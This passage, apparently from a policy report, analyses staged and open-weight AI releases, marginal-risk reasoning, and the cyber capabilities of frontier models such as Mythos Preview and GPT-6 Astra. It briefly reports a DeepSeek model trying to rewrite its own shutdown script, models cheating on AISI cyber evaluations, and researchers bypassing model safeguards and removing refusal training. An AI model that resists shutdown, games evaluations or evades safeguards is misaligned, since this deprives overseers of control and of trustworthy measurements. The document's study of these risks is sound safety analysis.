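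For this reason, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, didn't think the staged release was particularly useful, but she thought the precedent might be. Both judgments seem about right. OpenAI couldn't keep the capability from the public for long, so the delay can't have prevented much harm. Leahy's change of mind shows that one company's caution can influence others, but Gokaslan and Cohen's decision shows that a few people who disagree can undo that influence.

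GPT-2's staged release also had a design flaw. OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so it could not have withdrawn a version that turned out to be harmful. It could only withhold the next version. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, through an API instead.

According to The Decoder, the industry afterwards mostly preferred to add safeguards and then release, though staged release did not disappear entirely. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists staged release among the controls that developers should use where appropriate. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it had a more definite plan than OpenAI for using the time. It planned to test and refine the new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models as capable as Mythos to everyone.

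### GLM-5.3's two weeks

The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, with a hosted service before the weights. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then customers got access, and finally Z.ai published the weights. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that customers could use the model from 14 August and that the company promised the weights in roughly two weeks, after more safety evaluation and hardening. Z.ai published them on 28 August.

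Z.ai had reason to be careful with GLM-5.3 because the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Z.ai had built it from the same base as its previous model, with more post-training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3* that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model was slightly better than Fable 5 at a standard test of finding flaws but worse than the leading closed models at exploiting them.

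Hosting the model first was sensible, but two weeks is a short time to discover misuse. Z.ai had also announced roughly when it would publish the weights before it finished evaluating the model. Waiting has option value only if the developer might change its decision, and a company that has promised the weights to its users will find it awkward to withhold them. The extra hardening may have helped anyway, at least against people who don't know how to remove it.

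A longer wait might have helped defenders more. In tests with Chinese security teams, Z.ai's systems had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. At launch, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of these, while thousands were still under embargo as it notified the projects. Each extra month between launching the hosted service and releasing the weights would have given maintainers more time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers could run a similar tool unobserved.

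Zhipu keeps a little control over the largest users through GLM-5.3's licence, but the licence is unlikely to affect a criminal gang. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that organisations with a yearly turnover above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service.

### Zones for open weights

In November 2026, Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which adapts general advice on managing AI risk to open weights. It starts from the same asymmetry as Arrow and Fisher's forest example, that a developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later but can't take them back after that.

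Tse and colleagues conclude that a model with open weights should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. The developer of an open model should judge it by what a well-resourced group could get it to do by retraining it. The developer should also assume that unskilled people will benefit from that group's work, since an expert team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. How much danger is tolerable depends on how well society can withstand it. If hospitals became much better at repairing their software, a developer could reasonably publish a model that it would have held back a year earlier.

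The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered | Publishes the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, or limits access while it evaluates publishing the weights |
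| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome set in advance as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

Irreversibility matters most in the yellow zone, the middle level of risk. A developer could manage this risk in a hosted model with identity checks and filters, but loses those controls when it publishes the weights. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but attackers can often undo it by training the model on a small number of harmful examples. Tse and colleagues regard filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, though it helps less with code. They also advise developers to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk for open weights, which would justify a larger margin of safety.

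One yellow-zone option is to let approved users download the weights. This resembles trusted access but is much harder to reverse, because a single user can leak a copy. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

If a developer discovers that a model belongs in the red zone after publishing it, it can only help others cope, for instance by warning likely victims or asking hosting sites to remove copies. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the form of release, so a good safety record as a hosted service would not be enough to justify publishing the weights. They also recommend reviewing whether small risks have accumulated over several releases.

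The framework gives developers a sensible order for their reasoning, but leaves the boundaries between zones to their overall judgement. It also calls for some caution because Z.ai helped write it, and it presents the company's own release of GLM-5.3 as a good example.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose downloadable models became popular worldwide in 2025, published its *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on 3 December 2026. The policy commits the company to open weights in general but sets conditions for its most capable models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek must approve a hosted service and a release of weights separately.

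The company assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the AI. In each area it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones.

| Level | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
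| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of red lines, added safeguards, tests without service filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As a rule, no publication unless the analysis shows a documented margin of safety below the red lines; committee approval |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the company sets the level separately for each area, not by an overall ranking. A model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at persuasion would therefore face the strictest conditions. This approach suits open weights because releasing them makes every ability available at once. Impersonation is not a separate area, though some uses might count as harmful manipulation.

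Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that surround its hosted service, since people who download the model don't get them. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. That behaviour is a malfunction rather than misuse, but the difference shows that judging downloadable weights by the hosted product would be misleading. Retraining the model to be malicious, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is a harsher test than removing filters.

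Inc. Russia reports that if a model fails, DeepSeek could postpone publication, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, and could still offer the model through its website and API. Its competitors Alibaba and Tencent have already released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking skills, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

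The policy is a real change for an industry that has published little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the same report. DeepSeek now promises to state in each new model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish the model.

Outsiders will still find it hard to check the most important decisions. DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement, gives no numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis behind an L3 margin. Its ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the company's own teams, including product and operations, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek does separate the staff who test a model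 from those who release it, which should reduce the pressure on the testers.

The levels are also relative to what other developers have released, so a model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer if another developer published a stronger one. For an L2 model, DeepSeek has to consider a phased release but doesn't have to use one, so it could publish the weights as soon as the tests and approvals were complete, without first running the model as a hosted service to see how people misused it.

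## Marginal risk and what other developers do

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other developers have already released, and so do many arguments for publishing weights. These arguments rest on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a library book explains it equally well.

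Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open weights. They applied them to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from voice cloning to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six showed on its own that open weights had made society less safe, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

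### Six steps for a model that writes phishing messages

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that writes fluent, personal messages. It fears that criminals will use the model for spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a fake message to its recipient. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The developer first identifies the threat, meaning who would attack, with what resources, and how. Here it is a small gang that wants hospital staff passwords. A state agency with its own programmers would need a separate analysis.

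The developer next considers the existing risk, which is what the gang can do without open models. The gang already sends 100,000 messages a month, which its members write themselves. The developer then considers the existing defences. Spam filters stop 95% of the messages, and 2% of the people who receive the other 5,000 type in their passwords, so the gang steals 100 passwords a month.

The developer can look for evidence of marginal risk only after that. Suppose a trial finds that the new model's messages would fool 4% of recipients, giving the gang 200 passwords. The number the model adds depends on what the gang would have used instead.

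| What the gang would otherwise use | Passwords stolen without the new model | Passwords the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own writing | 100 | 100 |
| A hosted model that sometimes refuses | 170 | 30 |
| An older open-weight model | 190 | 10 |

Kapoor and colleagues allow marginal risk to be measured against different baselines, and they warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, since its safeguards can fail too. A hosted model's filter would have trouble recognising a phishing gang's requests, because a fake message from the payroll department reads much like a real one. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that spam filters catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. That is a good reason not to assume that every convincing message will claim a new victim, although a model that words each message differently might get past filters that look for repeated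 text.

The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. If better filters stopped 97.5% of the messages, only 2,500 would arrive and the gang would again get 100 passwords. The new model might help train those filters.

Finally, the developer states its uncertainties and assumptions. The biggest assumption here is that the gang still sends 100,000 messages. If the model saved the gang enough writing time to send twice as many, the gang would steal 400 passwords with the old filters, and the doubling would matter more than the choice of baseline. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, one of the seven that Kapoor and colleagues checked, described the threat but left out existing defences, uncertainty and evidence of marginal risk.

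Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open weights to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. In rating the software risk low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but they are much less safe now that anyone can download GLM-5.3.

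### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI used marginal risk to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made a copy of the model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. The researchers assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They compared this copy with o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. For biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

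On professional-level hacking puzzles, the worsened copy did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. On simulated company networks, every model scored zero unless it was given hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching for flaws in private, but probably not on a live system without being noticed.

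In biology, the worsened copy of gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It did about as well as o3 in outside tests and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was already available, and OpenAI published the weights.

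That conclusion can be disputed on several points, most of which Wallace and colleagues raise themselves. They did not alter the rival models in the same way, so those models might have been closer to gpt-oss than the scores suggest. But better tools and more training examples might have raised gpt-oss's scores. Some scores had margins of error several percentage points wide. The comparison also left out how cheap or easy each model was to alter, which might matter a lot to a criminal.

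The cybersecurity comparison is also limited because its only baseline was o3, a hosted model. OpenAI could monitor o3 users and cut them off, so a weaker model that criminals could run unobserved might still have added risk. The poor results on simulated networks are better evidence that gpt-oss was safe to publish than its score relative to o3, because they don't depend on what anyone else had released.

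### When an equal model is already available

Supporters of a release often argue that withholding a model prevents no attacks once somebody else has published an equally capable one, because nobody can withdraw the published model and attackers will use it instead. On this view, withholding only deprives honest users of the new model.

Kaivanto's formula partly supports the argument. Harm that will happen whatever the developer does belongs in both R₁ and W₁, so it cancels out. In the earlier example, a mistaken release caused 20 units of harm. If attackers could cause 18 of those units with another company's model, withholding would prevent only 2. The cost ratio would fall from 20 to 2, so the developer should release many more models.

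But honest users can download the other company's model too. If it gives them 90% of the new model's benefit, mistakenly withholding the new model loses 0.1 units instead of 1, and the ratio is back to 20. The argument for release therefore works only when the existing model is a better substitute for attackers than for everyone else. That might be true of a new model that is no better at hacking but much better at Swahili, but it is less likely for one whose main improvement is in finding software flaws.

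The existing model also has to match the new one in the relevant ability and be available in the same form. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models at hacking, so publishing the weights of a model that matches the best closed ones would give attackers an open-weight model this capable months sooner.

Some developers have written this argument into their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI relax its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

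Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The conditions rule out the worst case, in which two companies take turns undercutting each other's safeguards, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. They still allow OpenAI's safeguards to fall to just above those of the least careful developer, provided OpenAI judges that the total risk stays about the same. It would make that judgement itself, with a competitor's product already on sale. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company would revise its rules, so the clause may change.

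Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

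Anthropic may therefore go ahead partly because its models add little to a risk that other developers impose anyway. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

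Conversely, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, its policy is to delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or it no longer has a significant lead. This is consistent, since a company with no rivals can't blame them for the harm. But the policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as the destabilisation of global systems, so it would rarely affect a decision about voice-cloning fraud.

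### Ten small increases

Each developer can be right that its own model adds little while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each adds 10% to the risk already present. The risk is then

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start. If people would have tolerated no more than double the original risk, the eighth release crosses the limit, although its developer adds the same 10% as the first. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their study of gpt-oss, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

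One remedy is to compare every model with what was possible at a fixed date. OpenAI does this in another part of its *Preparedness Framework*, where it decides which capabilities to track by asking whether a harm would have been possible with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021). With a fixed baseline, the eighth developer would find a risk 114% above the original level, instead of 10% above the previous one.

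The Frontier Model Forum warned that a fixed baseline could put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. It is also unclear what the eighth developer could achieve by stopping, because the first seven models would still leave the risk 95% above the original. A developer needs the marginal figure to judge the effect of its own decision, while governments, or the developers acting together, need the total to know when to intervene.

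The calculation leaves out improvements in defences. If better filters and faster repairs cut the risk by 5% after each release, ten releases would multiply it by about 1.6 instead of 2.6. If they cut it by about 9%, the risk wouldn't grow at all. The calculation also assumes that every new model is useful to attackers, but a gang that already has a good phishing model gains little from a tenth one that is no better. Steady increases of 10% are therefore more plausible when each model is noticeably better than the last.

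### Five developers and one mistake

Marginal risk is a reason to be less careful when a rival has already released an equal model. But when several developers could release a model and none has yet, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to be more careful.

In their model, each of N people can take some action alone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of the action with some random error. If the action is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability p of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

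1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five developers each have a 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten developers it is 89%. For five developers to be as safe as one, each would have to reduce its chance of error from 20% to about 4.4%. The harmful release happens even though nobody in this model is greedy or reckless, because the most optimistic developer decides for everybody, as Gokaslan and Cohen did when they published their copy of GPT-2 while Leahy held back.

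The formula holds only if the developers' errors are independent, which is doubtful. Developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so they may all overlook the same danger. If their judgements were identical, the chance of a harmful release would be 20%, however many developers there were. If their judgements were partly shared, it would be between 20% and 67%. Commercial pressure raises the chance, because a company that wants to sell a model is more likely to misjudge it in favour of release. If this raised each developer's chance of error to 30%, the chance of a harmful release with five independent developers would be 83%.

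Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence, or each could demand a more favourable estimate before acting. In one of their examples, a person deciding alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but each of four people should wait for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. They could also vote. If five developers accepted a majority decision, a harmful release would require at least three of them to be wrong, and its probability would fall from 67% to about 6%.

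A vote among developers on whether to release a model would be hard to arrange between competitors in the United States and China, and a developer that intended to ignore the result could still take part. National laws would help only within each country, since the most permissive country would decide for the rest. But a developer can take its rivals' decisions into account without a vote or a law. If four rivals have had an equally able model for months and none has published the weights, the fifth should treat their restraint as evidence that it may have missed something, unless they are only protecting their sales.

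The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If a beneficial model needed the approval of five bodies, and each had a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, there would be a 67% chance that at least one blocked it. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, because much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection. One reply is that people remember the dissidents who were right better than those who were wrong. Another is that a good model usually becomes available when several developers can release it. If each of the five had a 20% chance of wrongly withholding a beneficial model, there would be a 0.03% chance that all five did. One developer's excessive caution then matters less, at least while its rivals can offer an equivalent model.

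### The case for open weights

Kapoor and colleagues limit their six steps to the risks of a release. They note that a developer also has to count the benefits to honest users, and they describe several that come from open weights. Outside researchers can examine a model closely and repeat experiments on it years later, even if its developer has stopped offering it. They can also do research that ordinary safeguards would prevent, such as simulating how people behave online, including when they are abusive. Companies can build products without paying to train a model, and if they adapt many different models, a single flaw is less likely to affect everyone at once.

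Kapoor and colleagues caution that researchers often need the training data as well as the weights, and that open models don't make the market for AI chips less concentrated.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July, makes a broader case for open weights. About two dozen technology companies and organisations signed it at first (AI News, 2026), and by August it had about 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models are not safe merely because they are closed, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. The signatories acknowledge that developers lose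 control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose responding with a ban, and ask governments to avoid premature restrictions and help start-ups and researchers get computing power.

Anthropic did not sign. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a ban on open models, which he considers protectionist and ineffective, but wants stronger safety testing for all models, open and closed. Opposing a ban is compatible with wanting stronger testing, because an argument against banning open weights in general doesn't show that a company should publish any particular model.

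Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models, which create business for companies that sell chips, rent out computers or build applications. Their argument about competition is still good, because customers who can switch to a model they run themselves are less exposed to one provider's prices and decisions. Anthropic's customers discovered this exposure when the company suspended Fable 5.

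The letter's comparison with open-source software, made in support of outside scrutiny, is weaker. Maintainers repair the flaws that volunteers find in an open-source program, and users install the new version. If a researcher finds that a published model helps attackers, the developer can improve the next model, but the attackers will keep the old one.

Probably the strongest argument for open weights is that they give access to defenders whom vetting leaves out, such as the staff of a small clinic. But the benefit of a new release to defenders should also be measured against the models already available. They can already download GLM-5.3, so a developer deciding whether to publish a stronger model should count only the flaws that defenders would find with the new model but miss with GLM-5.3. It should then ask how many of those flaws defenders could fix before attackers found them with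 the same weights.

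## Code generation and cyberattack

A model gets most of its hacking ability from learning to write code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Claude Mythos Preview's unusual hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning.

### From writing code to breaking it

Many security flaws start as a mistaken assumption. For example, a programmer might set aside memory for a 100-character name and forget to check the length of what a user types. If someone enters 200 characters, the extra ones overwrite whatever the program stores next in memory. Usually the program crashes, but sometimes an attacker can choose the extra characters so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions.

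To repair the flaw, a programmer reads the code, notices the missing check and confirms the problem by entering a long name. An attacker starts the same way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery (finding the weakness) from exploit development (working out how to take advantage of it). An attacker needs both, but a defender mainly needs discovery. A working exploit still helps a defender prove that a flaw is real and urgent.

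This kind of work suits AI models because the results are easy to check. A model can try something, see whether the program crashes and try again without anyone judging its work. Clear results also let testers measure progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does so by the length of the tasks a model can finish, counted in the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

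The length of tasks that models can manage grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, a developer that holds a model back for six months should expect the best models to manage tasks about 2.4 times as long by the time it releases its own.

These measurements have errors in both directions. AISI made the February estimate with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and later showed that models can do harder tasks when testers raise such limits. It also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores. Even so, the case for delay is stronger here than for impersonation or persuasion, because testers can watch a model break into a practice system and defenders can use the extra time to repair their software.

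### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It believed models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other AI developers to reach this level before long and feared that some would be less careful.

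Anthropic gave three examples involving flaws that maintainers had already repaired. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. For many flaws that nobody had repaired yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but the company can use it later to prove what it knew and when.

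The launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used the model to search their own systems for flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws partners had fixed.

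Britain's business secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to company leaders on 15 April that AISI had found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the biggest gains were in simulated attacks with many steps. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, and it became the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

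Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, pointing out that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released publicly without leading to a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each of the two abilities.

One analysis combined about fifteen tests of exploit development into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics who doubted that Mythos Preview was better had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier internal version of it, and those two were about equally good. Others had relied on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

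Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away a lot of computing time to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

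The review strengthens the case for the restriction. If Epoch AI is right, defenders could have done much of their search for flaws with earlier models, while Mythos Preview had improved sharply at turning flaws into attacks, the ability attackers need. That improvement also helped defenders, because Mythos Preview was better at showing which flaws were real and which were dangerous, saving human experts time.

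On 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that without safeguards the model could help people do serious damage. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the most dangerous ones. This arrangement has an advantage over refusal, because a programmer whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

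Anthropic had always made wider release depend on better safeguards, and it launched Fable 5 about four weeks before its 90-day deadline for reporting on repairs. The Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which needed repair as a result. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented a new version, with changes made in response to customers' complaints about the safeguards and the storage of their data. In October, the company opened three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

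### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement by starting its trusted-access programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, then adding higher tiers in April. Members of those tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work. For GPT-5.5 in May, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive models to adopt logins that resist phishing. Otherwise a criminal could have got past the vetting by stealing an approved user's password.

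The tiers differ widely in what they allow. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in tests in August, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%, and the version for approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue responded to 2%, so defenders with ordinary approval got hardly more help with this kind of work than the public did.

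OpenAI had rated all of these models "High" for cyber capability. The next level is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for its coming model, Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

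By 1 September it was sure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Because the flaws in ExploitBench might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Expert testers then watched it break out of a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, also reports large gains on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the "Elite" class.

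OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying customers two days later. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), this version lacked the advanced cyber abilities that had led to the rating. Defenders in Daybreak Blue were to get those abilities after the first testers.

Whether a public version really lacks those abilities depends on its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round them, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers behind the refusals, including classifiers and a stricter setting for accounts that look risky. Outsiders have not always been able to check such layers.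 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a technique that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version before the launch.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest to date, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The fictional company does sensitive research and has separate systems for its corporate staff, network managers and researchers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the network's defences, including encrypted internal traffic, software that watches each machine for attacks, and a dedicated computer for administrators.

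Unlike AISI's April tests, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to discover. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and its only instruction was to take administrative control of the research systems.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
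| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% under these conditions. To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

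The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the public versions' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. One Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security patches. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Zero Energy therefore shows what a model can do once it has access to the internal network, which real attackers often have to gain first. AISI plans to test starting points both inside and outside the network next time.

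Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters most for misuse. But the test may also understate the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that many real networks are less secure than the one tested. A bigger budget or a person steering the model could also improve its results. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

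The test is good evidence that the line between OpenAI's High and Critical tiers marks a real difference. The model that OpenAI had rated High failed every time. The two Astra models did something very close to what the definition of Critical describes, which is carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. The match is not exact because the network had no security staff and the models started inside it.

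AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test it built, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the specialists who built the test were wrong by at least several months, a developer forecasting what its own next model can do needs a wide margin of safety.

### The head-start argument

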